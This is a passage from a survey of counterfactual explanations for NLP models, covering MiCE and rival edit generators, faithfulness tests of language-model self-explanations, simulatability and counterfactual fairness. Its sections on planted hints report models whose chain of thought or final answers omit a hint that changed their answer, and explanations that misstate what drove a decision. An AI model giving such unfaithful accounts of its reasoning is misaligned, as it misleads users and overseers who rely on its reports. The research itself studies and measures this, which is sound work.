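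*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) observed that NLP researchers still seldom discussed contrastive explanations. Most methods highlighted the words that supported a prediction. Ross and colleagues, who built MiCE, object that highlights don't specify the foil. In their example, the answer to "Where can you find a clean pillow case that is not in use?" is "the drawer", and the explanation depends on the foil. If the foil is "on the bed", the explanatory edit deletes "not", because pillow cases in use are on beds. If the foil is "in the laundry hamper", the edit changes "clean" to "dirty".

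If a task has only two labels, the foil must be the one the model didn't predict. With more labels, someone has to choose the foil, and Miller warns that people often don't state theirs. In their experiments, Ross and colleagues used the label to which the model gave the second-highest probability, which may not be the one a user has in mind.

### How MiCE finds an edit

MiCE fills the gaps with a version of the language model T5, called the editor. The classifier under study stays fixed.

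The first stage trains the editor. For each training text, MiCE measures how strongly each token affects the classifier's score for a label $y$:

$$s_i = \left\lVert \frac{\partial z_y(x)}{\partial e_i} \right\rVert_1$$

Here $z_y(x)$ is the classifier's raw score for the label, and $e_i$ is the list of numbers that represents token $i$ inside the classifier. The formula adds up the absolute values of the derivatives, so a large $s_i$ means a slight change to the token's representation would move the score a lot. MiCE hides between 20% and 55% of the tokens, starting with the most influential, and writes the label in front of the text. The editor then learns to restore the hidden words, and so learns which words go with which label, for example that "slow" is likelier than "quick" to follow "the service was" when the label is "negative". The label can be the correct one or the predicted one.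 Predicted labels suit users who have no access to the labelled training data.

In the second stage, MiCE writes the foil in front of the text it has to explain and hides the most influential tokens again. The editor fills the gaps with words that suit the new label. A binary search of up to four steps sets the share of tokens to hide, between 0% and 55%. It tries a smaller share if the classifier's answer changed and a larger one if it did not. At each step the editor writes 15 versions.

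If none of them changes the answer to the foil, MiCE uses a beam search. It keeps the three versions for which the classifier gives the foil the highest probability and starts another round from each, with a limit of three rounds. A later round can therefore involve 3 × 4 × 15 = 180 edited texts. Finding an edit for one film review took about 15 seconds on average.

Ross and colleagues tested MiCE in 2020 on three tasks, with models that are very small by present standards. These are the results when the editor learned from predicted labels:

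| | IMDB film reviews | Newsgroup posts | RACE reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate (predicted label) | 100% | 99.2% | 91.5% |
| Words changed | 17.3% | 26.1% | 33.1% |
| Fluency (loss ratio, ideally 1) | 0.981 | 0.968 | 0.981 |

Training the editor on correct labels raised the flip rate on RACE to 94.5% and left the other figures nearly the same.

MiCE's flip rate on film reviews is high largely because the method keeps searching until the classifier changes its answer. Even an editor with no special training flipped 99.5% of the reviews, but it changed 36.0% of the words. Training the editor therefore mainly made the edits smaller.

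Other methods change fewer words than MiCE and flip nearly as many predictions. *TIGTEC* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2023) retested MiCE on 1,000 short film reviews with a different classifier. MiCE flipped the prediction for 99.6% of the reviews and changed 18.0% of the words. The paper's own method, which replaces one influential word at a time, flipped 98.2% and changed 4.2%. An older method, CLOSS, flipped 97.3% and changed only 2.3%. The size of an edit matters for an explanation because a reader who sees 35 words changed in a 200-word review knows that the changes together were enough to flip the prediction, but not which of them were necessary. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that part of a MiCE edit might have been enough.

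### What the edits revealed about the classifier

One of MiCE's edits to a favourable film review changed the rating at the end from 7/10 to 4/10 and left the praise unchanged. The classifier's prediction switched from "positive" to "negative". This suggested that the classifier relied on numerical ratings and gave little weight to the rest of the review.

To see whether this was a general habit, Ross and colleagues took the 902 edits that changed at most 5% of a review. For each token $t$ they compared its share of all removals, $p_r(t)$, with its share of all the tokens in the original reviews, $p(t)$:

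$$\text{removal ratio}(t) = \frac{p_r(t)}{p(t)}$$

If "7/10" made up 0.01% of the original tokens but 0.5% of the removals, its ratio would be 50. The MiCE paper calculates a similar ratio for insertions. When the foil was "negative", the tokens with the highest removal ratios were "10/10", "8/10", "7/10", "9" and "enjoyable", and those with the highest insertion ratios included "1", "4", "awful" and "disappointed". When the foil was "positive", MiCE tended to remove low ratings and insert "10".

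The ratios are weaker evidence than the single edit. The editor had learned from the same reviews, which may partly explain why it inserts ratings. The edit from 7/10 to 4/10 doesn't have this weakness, because nothing else in the review changed.

An edit can also help diagnose a particular mistake. In one RACE story, Mark takes a frightening ride in his friend George's small plane and afterwards thanks him for "those two trips", meaning his first and his last. Asked how often Mark went up in the plane, the classifier answered "twice". MiCE used the correct answer, "only once", as the foil and changed "two trips" to "tricks", and the classifier then answered correctly. A developer might conclude that the classifier took the joke literally and test it on other non-literal language.

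### Why the correct label is irrelevant

Neither edit changed the correct label, since the review is still full of praise and Mark still flew once. Both would therefore fail as training or test items of the kind described in the previous section. They are still useful as explanations because the classifier's answer changed when it should not have, or changed from wrong to right for a reason the developer can inspect.

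Wachter and colleagues give the philosophical reason. Their explanations have the form "if $q$ were false, S would not believe $p$", which is a claim about S and not about the world. Someone who trusts a stranger only because the stranger is a Capricorn would not have trusted a Scorpio, even though star signs have nothing to do with honesty. An explanation of that trust that left out the star sign because it is a bad reason would be false.

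Likewise, if the researcher had required the soup review's correct label to change as well, the search would have excluded the edit that replaces "but" with "and" and returned one that makes the service quick, so the researcher would have missed the shortcut.

Such edits are unsuitable as training data if they carry the classifier's labels. Ross and colleagues warn that training on them could strengthen the biases they expose.

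### Are these explanations just adversarial examples?

An edit that changes the model's answer but not a human reader's looks like an attack on the model. Wachter and colleagues concede that an adversarial change to an image is essentially "a counterfactual by a different name". *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which popular methods for generating counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are equivalent, and derives upper limits on the distance between their results. This raises the question of why the output of the same computation should count as an explanation in one case and an attack in the other.

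Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, examine two differences that Wachter and colleagues had proposed between adversarial attacks and good explanations. The first was that attacks usually make tiny changes to many variables, while a good explanation changes only a few. Browne and Swift reply that changing one pixel is often enough to make an image classifier fail, and that such a change explains nothing. The second was that adversarial images lie slightly outside the space of real images and so do not describe a possible world. But people have printed adversarial images and photographed them with cheap cameras, and the photographs still fooled the classifier. An attacker can also place such images in the world deliberately.

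Browne and Swift argue that whether an edit explains a decision depends on whether what it changes means something to people. Income means something to a loan applicant, so a change in income explains the decision even if it also shows that the decision was unjust. A single pixel has no such meaning, and they class single letters with pixels as raw data. On this view, replacing one letter of "service" with another would explain little, but replacing "but" with "and" does explain something, because readers know what both words do.

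A loan example from Freiesleben shows how much the purpose matters. An applicant who discovers that the model favours people with pets could attack it by claiming two more pets than she has, and so obtain the loan. The bank's engineers would learn from the same discovery that their model relies on something it should ignore.

Ross and colleagues distinguish adversarial examples from contrastive edits by their aims. Adversarial methods are meant to find errors, while MiCE accepts any edit that changes the model's answer to the foil, whether the new answer is right or wrong. They also say that methods that attack a model by paraphrasing cannot produce contrastive edits, but their own definition requires only that the classifier's answer become the foil. A paraphrase that achieves this is a contrastive edit, and it shows that the classifier is sensitive to wording. Some explanations are therefore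 adversarial examples, and these are worth having if a person can understand the change.

The second part of the objection is that a classifier may change its answer only because an edit has produced text unlike its training data, in which case the edit reveals little about how the classifier handles ordinary text. This is why MiCE uses a language model as its editor and Ross and colleagues measure fluency. Their loss ratios of nearly 1 are reassuring, but the editor and the model that scored fluency were both versions of T5, so the scores may be biased towards the editor's style. When Bhan and colleagues used GPT-2 to score fluency, MiCE's edits had about 35% higher perplexity than the original reviews. A fluent edit could also still be an adversarial attack, since many newer attack methods produce fluent text.

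Fluent edits may also have little to do with the classifier. Bhan and colleagues tested Polyjuice, the general-purpose generator, by having it write three edits of each review and keeping the one closest in meaning to the original. Only 60.8% of the kept edits changed the predicted label, although they altered 72.2% of the words. Bhan and colleagues attribute this to Polyjuice writing its edits without using the classifier. An explanation therefore has to depend on the classifier, as MiCE's edits do.

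### The demand for realistic text

*Generating Realistic Natural Language Counterfactuals* (Robeer, Bex and Feelders, 2021) goes beyond fluency and asks for realistic text, meaning text that is indistinguishable from other texts in its domain. A realistic tweet can therefore contain grammatical errors that would look odd in a film review. The paper contrasts this with the older approach of deleting words until the label changes, which can turn "I loved how the police helped me solve my case" into "how the police helped me solve my". A realistic edit would be "I hated how the police helped me solve my case".

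CounterfactualGAN trains two networks against each other. A generator turns the numerical representation of a text into one that fits the target label. A discriminator learns to distinguish real texts from generated ones and to imitate the labels of the classifier under study. The training also penalises the generator if it cannot turn its result back into the original, which discourages changes unrelated to the label. Finally, the program generates several candidates and keeps the one for which the real classifier's output is closest to the target.

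In one study, 196 native English speakers compared the method's texts with those of four other methods. They found the method's texts more natural in 51% to 84% of comparisons, depending on the rival method and on the dataset or classifier. Robeer and colleagues deliberately did not ask them whether the new label was correct, because the edits were meant to explain the classifier, which may not judge texts as people do.

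CounterfactualGAN was less reliable at reaching the target label. On sentences from film reviews, agreement between the target and the classifier's answer, measured by F1, ranged from 0.80 to 0.90 for three classifiers, and no other method exceeded 0.70. On NLI, agreement was only 0.46 to 0.53, although most other methods did worse. MiCE can keep searching until an edit works, whereas CounterfactualGAN generates its candidates in a single pass.

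Robeer and colleagues also depart from the usual preference for small edits. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* points out that attackers often want a change nobody will notice. Robeer and colleagues argue that an explanation needs a noticeable change, because a reader learns nothing from a change they miss. They therefore measure how far the edit moves the meaning of the text and treat larger distances as better. A larger distance cannot always be better, since a completely unrelated text would then get the highest score, and Robeer and colleagues leave open how large the change should be.

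### Choosing between equally small edits

Two equally small edits can differ in how much they explain. In *Let the CAT out of the bag*, Chemmengath, Azad and colleagues (2022) describe a classifier that labels the headline "Many technologies may be a waste of time and money, researcher says" as "Sci-Tech". Replacing "technologies" with "jobs" changes the label to "Business", and so does replacing "time" with "investment". The researchers find the first edit more informative because the second leaves the headline about technology.

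Their method, CAT, adds topics to the search. They trained classifiers to recognise 42 topics, such as medicine, politics and cryptography. If $\zeta_i(x)$ is the score of text $x$ for topic $i$, CAT looks for the edit that maximises

$$\begin{aligned}&\max_i|\zeta_i(x')-\zeta_i(x)| \;-\; \beta\, n_\tau(x,x') \;+\; \lambda\max_{j\neq y}\bigl([f(x')]_j-[f(x)]_y\bigr)\\ &+\; \eta\, p_{\text{LM}}(x') \;-\; \nu\, d_{\text{Lev}}(x,x')\end{aligned}$$

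where $n_\tau$ is the number of topics whose score changes by more than a threshold $\tau$. The first two terms favour an edit that changes at least one topic a lot but few topics overall. The third favours a new label $j$ over the original label $y$. The last two reward text that a language model finds probable and penalise edit distance. The Greek letters in front of the terms set their relative weight. The user sees the edit together with the topics it added or removed.

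In the headline "New Human Species Discovered", CAT changes "Discovered" to "influenza", and the classifier's label changes from "Sci-Tech" to "World". CAT reports that the edit added medicine and removed cryptography. The original headline has nothing to do with cryptography, so the topic classifiers behind this report also make mistakes. Another edit changes "File-Swapping" to "Salary-Swapping" in a headline about the owner of Kazaa, a file-sharing program, and the label becomes "Sports". Chemmengath and colleagues infer that the classifier treats Kazaa as a sports team. But few headlines contain "salary-swapping", so the label may have changed just because the text is strange.

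On 500 news headlines, CAT and MiCE both changed the predicted label every time, but CAT changed 19% of the words and MiCE 42%. Chemmengath and colleagues also ran two studies in which a total of 75 participants used an explanation to guess the classifier's label for a headline. People did better with CAT than with MiCE or GYC, another generator, and rated CAT's explanations as easier to understand. CAT's list of topics made its explanations more appealing, but in the comparison with MiCE, people guessed about as well without it. Neither study included a group that saw only the headlines, so some correct guesses may have come from the headlines rather than the explanations.

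## Checking what a model says about its own decisions

MiCE and similar methods explain a prediction by searching for an edit that changes it. One can also ask a language model why it gave an answer. Such self-explanations are easy to produce and read, but they can be wrong about the model. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately describes the model's decision-making process, and note that this process is usually unknown.

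Researchers can use counterfactuals to check a model's explanation of its answer indirectly. The explanation implies something about how the model would answer an edited text, and researchers can test this by running the model on that text. In one kind of test, the model writes an edit that is supposed to change its answer. In the other, researchers make the edit and check whether the model's explanation mentions it.

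### Asking the model for the edit

The first kind of test would catch the shortcut model from the soup example, which still answers "negative" to its own suggested edit, "but the service was quick". Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, used checks of this kind and found that the results depended on the model, the task and the type of explanation. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, adapted their procedure, which has three stages:

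1. The model labels a text.
2. The model receives the text and its label, with an instruction to make the smallest changes that would produce the opposite label.
3. The model labels the edited text in response to a new prompt.

The edit succeeds if it changes the model's predicted label, regardless of the correct label. In one of the paper's examples, the model wrongly answers that "An animal is running outside" entails "A dog is chasing a ball across a grassy field". It then changes "animal" to "cat" and answers that there is no entailment. The correct answer is "no entailment" both times, so the edit would be a poor addition to a contrast set, but it counts as a success here.

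Kalyvas and colleagues compared three ways of prompting. The baseline follows the stages above. In the chat-history variant, the model writes its edit in the same conversation as its first answer. In the rationale-guided variant, it first lists the words that caused its answer and may then change only those.

They tested ten open models from 2024 on film reviews and a two-label version of NLI. Besides the flip rate, they measured how many of a model's changes fell within passages that human annotators had marked as evidence for the label. The table gives percentages averaged over the three ways of prompting.

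| Task and model family | Flip rate, smallest model | Flip rate, largest model | Changes within marked evidence, smallest | Changes within marked evidence, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, Llama 3 (1B to 70B) | 4.2 | 89.3 | 33.4 | 50.0 |
| Film reviews, Qwen 2.5 (1.5B to 72B) | 12.4 | 87.3 | 29.8 | 58.5 |
| NLI, Llama 3 (1B to 70B) | 19.8 | 88.5 | 25.7 | 50.5 |
| NLI, Qwen 2.5 (1.5B to 72B) | 51.4 | 93.6 | 34.1 | 49.8 |

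The flip rate rose by about 12 points with each doubling in model size. Larger models also made more of their changes where people saw the evidence, but this is weaker support for faithfulness. In the soup review, a person would mark "slow" as the evidence. Changing it to "quick" would score perfectly for agreement with people but leave the shortcut model's answer the same, while changing "but" to "and" would change the answer despite scoring zero.

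With the rationale-guided prompt, too, edits could look right without being right. It produced the closest edits, and the ones that agreed best with people, in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that it lowered the flip rate, but their figures show that, compared with the baseline, it lowered the rate in nine combinations and raised it in eleven. The three largest Qwen models had lower flip rates with it on both tasks, and the 72B model's rate fell from 94.0% to 82.9% on film reviews.

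Flip rates are much lower on harder tasks. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on six datasets. On single sentences from film reviews, five of the seven reached the target label more than 90% of the time. On school mathematics problems, where the model had to rewrite a problem so that its own answer became a given number, none succeeded more than 13% of the time. In one case, Llama 3.1 70B had to change a problem about a box of sweets so that the answer became 25. It changed "2 pounds" of jelly beans to "3 pounds", which makes the correct answer 22, and then answered 26.

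These figures come from running the third stage in a fresh conversation. When Dehghanighobadi and colleagues kept the earlier stages in the conversation, Mistral Small's success rate on the mathematics problems rose from 0% to 86%, probably because the target number was still there to copy. On hypothetical decisions about loans and medical treatment, the success rate of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 33% to 9%. A result from the same conversation is therefore weak evidence of how the model would treat the edited text if it saw only that text.

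### Why a high flip rate is not enough

A model could also replace the whole soup review with "Everything was perfect". The shortcut model would label this "positive" because it contains no "but". If a model rewrote every text this way, its flip rate could be 100%, but its users would learn nothing about which words mattered. Gemma 2 27B's edits were somewhat like this in Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' tests. It changed its answer on 99% of its edited film-review sentences, but the average edit distance was 72% of the length of the longer of the two texts.

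To know how much of an edit was unnecessary, a researcher needs the smallest edit that would have worked. Ordinary text allows too many edits to check them all. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided this problem by using short descriptions built from two to four variables. One dataset describes houses by their floor area and their numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, which gives 1,600 possible houses. The researchers asked each model whether every one of them cost more than $1.5 million. They could then find the closest house $x^*$ that changed the model's answer and compare it with the model's own suggestion $x'$:

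$$\text{excess distance} = d(x, x') - d(x, x^*)$$

The distance $d$ divides the change in each variable by that variable's range and averages the results. Suppose a house has 5,000 square feet, two bedrooms, two bathrooms and two floors, and the model's answer would change at 6,000 square feet. That change has a distance of about 0.03. If the model instead gives the largest house in the dataset, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors, the distance is 0.65 and the excess is about 0.63. Both edits count equally towards the flip rate.

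OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, suggested exactly this largest house in 46% of the cases where it had to raise the price above the threshold. Mayne and colleagues tested it by asking for any edit that would change its answer and, in a separate instruction, for the smallest such edit.

| | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any edit: flip rate | 100% | 100% | 100% |
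| Any edit: excess distance | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Any edit: found the smallest | 4.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Smallest edit: flip rate | about 40% | about 40% | about 40% |
| Smallest edit: excess distance when it worked | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Smallest edit: found the smallest | 26.2% | 23.9% | 17.5% |

All seven models showed the same trade-off. They either changed far too much or stopped before their answer changed.

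The researchers checked whether the failures had simpler causes than a lack of self-knowledge. Poor arithmetic does not explain o3's failures, since o3 picked the closest of four candidates correctly in all 1,000 trials. Unstable answers explain few of Llama 3.3 70B's failures on income, because 91.4% of its failed edits also failed when the question was reworded in 50 ways. In 30 samples of its reasoning, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 never considered how it would answer the edited description. Telling it to do so raised its flip rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

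In this test, a good counterfactual changes the label the model predicts in a fresh conversation and differs from the original input little more than necessary. The model also has to find it without testing edits first. If it could keep testing edits, as MiCE does, it would probably give better explanations, but its success would no longer show that it could predict its own behavior.

### Editing the text and reading the explanation

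Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) introduced the second kind of test in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*. They inserted words into a text until a model's answer changed, then checked whether its explanation of the new answer mentioned any of those words. In one NLI example, the premise describes a man in a black suit and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit". The model answered "neutral". When the researchers changed the hypothesis to "A tall person in a blue suit", the model correctly answered "contradiction", but its explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention the color.

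If $W$ is the set of inserted words and $e'$ is the explanation of the answer to the edited text, the test counts $e'$ as unfaithful when

$$f(x') \neq f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad W \cap e' = \emptyset$$

One test used an editor, trained much like MiCE's, that proposed four insertions at each of four positions. For one model that answered commonsense questions, the insertions changed the answer on 53.8% of the test items. The model's explanation left out the inserted words in 86.2% of those cases, or 46.4% of all items. The 46.4% would rise if the researchers tried more insertions, because they would find more explanations with such omissions. The 86.2% is a better basis for comparing models, although it too depends on which words the editor inserts.

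A good counterfactual for this test must change the predicted label, and the edit must be easy to recognise in an explanation. It doesn't matter whether the correct label changes.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) object that explanations usually refer to ideas, such as a person's age, rather than single words, and that the insertion test examines only the explanation of the edited text, which may be less faithful than the explanation of the original. In their example, they asked GPT-3.5 to choose the better of two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. The explanations mentioned age, skills and character, but never gender.

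To apply this idea more widely, they had GPT-4o list the concepts in each question and write versions that replaced or removed one concept at a time. They collected 50 answers to each version, then scored each concept on how much changing it shifted the model's answers and how often the explanations named it as an influence. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two scores. An edit that leaves the answers unchanged is as useful as one that reverses them, because a faithful explanation should seldom cite a concept that has no effect.

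One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asks which of them is generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that this could not be determined.

| Concept | Effect on answers | Share of explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| What they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0.00 |

The plain correlation is −0.5. Matton and colleagues estimate −0.34, with a 90% interval from −0.92 to 0.28. Their estimate differs because their statistical model also uses information from other questions. In its explanations, GPT-4o attributed its answers to the ambiguity of the question. But when the question no longer mentioned the men's wealth, it often chose the man who was asking for help, so the mention of wealth had apparently made it cautious.

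Over 30 questions about social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical exam questions, the scores were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, in the same order. The intervals are too wide to rank the models with confidence. Individual cases are more informative. In a question about a patient who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it.

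### Planting a hint

Hint-insertion tests apply the same idea to a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The researcher checks that the model does not originally choose B on a multiple-choice question, then adds a sentence such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B." If the model switches to B, its reasoning should mention the professor. Unlike a contrast-set item, a good counterfactual here leaves the correct label unchanged. It adds a known influence that should not affect the answer, but that an honest account would have to mention if it did.

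Zaman and Srivastava tested three small models and found that when a hint changed a model's answer, the model's reasoning left out the hint in at least 80% of cases. In tests with two larger models, one of them a reasoning model, the rate was as low as 65%.

Results for newer reasoning models vary widely. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. The hints influenced 10,276 answers, or about 29% of the runs with a hint. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of these answers for Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than model size did.

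It also matters which text the researcher reads. Reasoning models write a long draft, often hidden from users, before giving a short answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examines 10,506 cases in which a model followed a misleading hint. In a keyword search, about 87.5% of the drafts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. In 11.8% of the cases, neither the draft nor the answer acknowledged it.

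These percentages are less exact than they look because they depend on what counts as an acknowledgment. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave acknowledgment rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. On hints that exploit the model's tendency to please, some of the methods agreed hardly more often than chance. In Zaman and Srivastava's study, only 36% of the mentions that the judge reported were real according to the researchers' own reading, and the judge found only 31% of the real ones.

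### Did the edit matter, or did it only disturb the text?

All these tests assume that a faithful explanation will mention any edit that changes the answer. The main objection, which Atanasova and colleagues raise themselves, is that an inserted word could change the answer indirectly, by making the model rely on some other part of the input. In the suit example, adding "blue" may have led the model to rely on "tall", as its explanation suggests. The explanation would then be accurate, even if the reasoning was bad, and the test would be wrong to reject it.

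One of their results fits this worry. When they also tried inserting random adjectives and adverbs, explanations on the NLI data left out these words in 54% to 60% of the cases where the answer changed, against 41% to 53% for the trained editor's words. Random words are more likely to make a text strange. But they are also rare in the training data, which could be why the explanations did not repeat them.

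Atanasova and colleagues reply that the answer did change when the word was added, so an explanation should still mention it. This is reasonable if a user wants to know what would have changed the answer, but less convincing as a reply about faithfulness, because a word can trigger a change without being the reason for the new answer. They also suspected that such side effects were rare for insertions, but did not test this.

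A better reply is to use edits that are unlikely to act as noise. Swapping the genders of two job candidates, for example, leaves the text as natural as before. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) has a GPT model write 20 coherent insertions for each text instead of drawing words from a dictionary. But even coherent edits can describe impossible cases. When Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) applied Matton and colleagues' method to breast-cancer records in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, some of the edited records were medically inconsistent.

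*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model's answers to the same question can also vary by chance between runs, so a single run is weak evidence. If a model answers "yes" in 60% of runs and "no" in the rest, two runs on an unedited question will disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). A researcher who compares one run before an edit with one run after it could easily mistake such a disagreement for an effect of the edit.

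*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems by repeating each experiment and trying several related edits. Its program, CHIVE, looks for odd behavior in a model's responses to real prompts, and another model then edits the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short function, `randomNum(max, min)`, in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the parameters `a` and `b` reduced this to one of 30. The names `upper` and `lower` also caused the error, while `multiplier` and `offset` suppressed it. If the edits had worked merely by disturbing the prompt, the error probably would not have followed the meanings of the names so closely.

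For their evaluation data, Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as effective if it changes the frequency of a behavior by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if the change is at most 15 points. Model judges then remove edits that alter several things at once and behaviors that shift for no apparent reason, such as a story's heroine changing from Sarah to Anna after a trivial rewording. These filters can make mistakes, but the study's main findings were the same without the filters.

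Zaman and Srivastava make a different defence of the explanations. They accept that the hint mattered, but argue that a short text cannot list every influence, so leaving one out may make an explanation incomplete without making it unfaithful. They sampled 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ responses that followed the hint also mentioned it:

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

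Here $n$ is the number of responses that followed the hint and $c$ is the number of those that mentioned it. With the professor hint and 16 responses, the figure for Gemma 3 4B was close to 0.9. It stayed below 0.5 for the other two small models, and it barely rose for hints hidden in formatting or metadata.

This is weak evidence that the explanations were merely incomplete. If a model mentions the hint in 13% of its responses, the chance that at least one of 16 responses mentions it is about 89%, but a user who reads only one would usually see no mention of it. Their second experiment is more persuasive. They took reasoning that was influenced by a hint but didn't mention it, and placed it after the same question with the hint removed. The answer suggested by the professor hint still became more likely, so the reasoning had carried part of the hint's influence and was not just a justification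 added afterwards.

### Predicting the model's next answer

Another test, simulatability, measures how well a reader of an explanation can predict the model's answer to an edited input. The explanation does not have to mention anything in particular. If the shortcut model's explanation for answering "negative" is that the service was slow, a reader will wrongly expect it to answer "positive" to "but the service was quick". A reader told that the model relies on the word "but" will correctly predict "negative".

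The reader might have guessed correctly anyway, so researchers measure predictions with and without the explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) writes the two phases as

$$\hat y_1 = P(x, y, x'), \qquad \hat y_2 = P(x, y, e, x')$$

where $P$ is the reader, $y$ is the model's original answer and $e$ is its explanation. The reader can be a person or another language model, and Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used both.

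Mayne and colleagues' 2026 study divides the improvement in accuracy by the largest improvement possible:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If readers predict 70% of answers without the explanation and 79% with it, the normalised gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. A negative value means the explanations misled them.

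A good counterfactual for this purpose need not change the model's answer, but the model's explanation must be relevant to how it will answer. Mayne and colleagues warn against changing the question too much. Suppose a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and its explanation compares their weights. Asking whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill would then mostly test the model's knowledge of dollar bills. They also think that changing only one thing at a time is too easy a test, since a model may combine several factors. They therefore used pairs of real records, such as those of two heart patients, that differed in at most two features.

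Five language models read explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and predicted their decisions on 7,000 pairs. Explanations from every model improved the predictions, with normalised gains of 11% to 37%. But 5% to 15% of explanations led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

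Most of the benefit came from having a sensible account of why anyone might give the answer, rather than from the model's self-knowledge. When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one by a different model that had given the same answer, the normalised gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 points, from averages between 30% and 36%.

Karvonen and colleagues found no sign of self-knowledge in a related test. They trained two models, each with about eight billion parameters, to predict whether an edit would change their own behavior. They also trained each model to predict this for the other. Each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own. This result is compatible with that of Mayne and colleagues, since the models and tasks differ and the advantage Mayne and colleagues measured was small.

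## Testing for unfair treatment: the answer should stay the same

Matton and colleagues swapped the genders of two candidates for a nursing job to see whether GPT-3.5's explanations mentioned gender. A fairness test can use the same swap, but only the model's decision matters. The researcher changes a detail about who the text mentions, such as their gender, religion, ethnicity or name, and assumes that the correct label stays the same. If the model's output changes, that counts against the model.

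The flip rate therefore cannot measure the quality of these edits. A high rate may come from an unfair model or from edits that changed more than they should have, and a low rate from a fair model or from edits too subtle to signal the group. The researcher has to establish separately that the two texts deserve the same answer.

### From a different person to a different word

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, started from decisions about people, such as the price of car insurance. They call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. Let $A$ be the person's group, $X$ the other recorded facts, $U$ the unobserved background factors and $\hat Y$ the model's prediction. For a person in group $a$ with recorded facts $x$, the prediction is counterfactually fair if

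$$\Pr\left[\hat Y_{a'}(U)=y \mid x, a\right] = \Pr\left[\hat Y_{a}(U)=y \mid x, a\right]$$

for every prediction $y$ and every other group $a'$. The subscript $a'$ means that we set the person's group to $a'$ and let everything that group membership causes change with it, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl's account of interventions. The background factors keep the values that fit what we know about the real person.

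In one of Kusner and colleagues' examples, aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else. Suppose a driver's liking for red cars is $X = U + A$, where $U$ is aggressiveness and $A$ is 1 for members of that race and 0 for others. A member with $U = 2$ has $X = 3$, but would have had $X = 2$ as a member of another race. An insurer that ignores race and charges by $X$ therefore overcharges this driver. The insurer can make the price fair by using race to calculate $X - A$, which is 2 in both cases, and charging by that instead.

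Applying this definition to a text would take a causal model of how a person's group affects everything else in the text. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, avoid this by changing only the words that name a group. If $\Phi(x)$ is the set of texts that such swaps produce from $x$, a classifier with score $f$ passes when

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } x' \in \Phi(x)$$

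where $\epsilon$ is the largest difference the researcher will tolerate. The average difference for one text is its gap:

$$\text{gap}(x) = \frac{1}{|\Phi(x)|}\sum_{x'\in\Phi(x)} |f(x) - f(x')|$$

Garg and colleagues tested classifiers that estimate the probability that a comment is toxic, meaning rude enough to drive people out of a discussion. The table gives the scores of three of them.

| Comment | Original classifier | Identity words masked | Trained to score pairs alike |
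|---|---|---|---|
| Some people are gay | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Some people are straight | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
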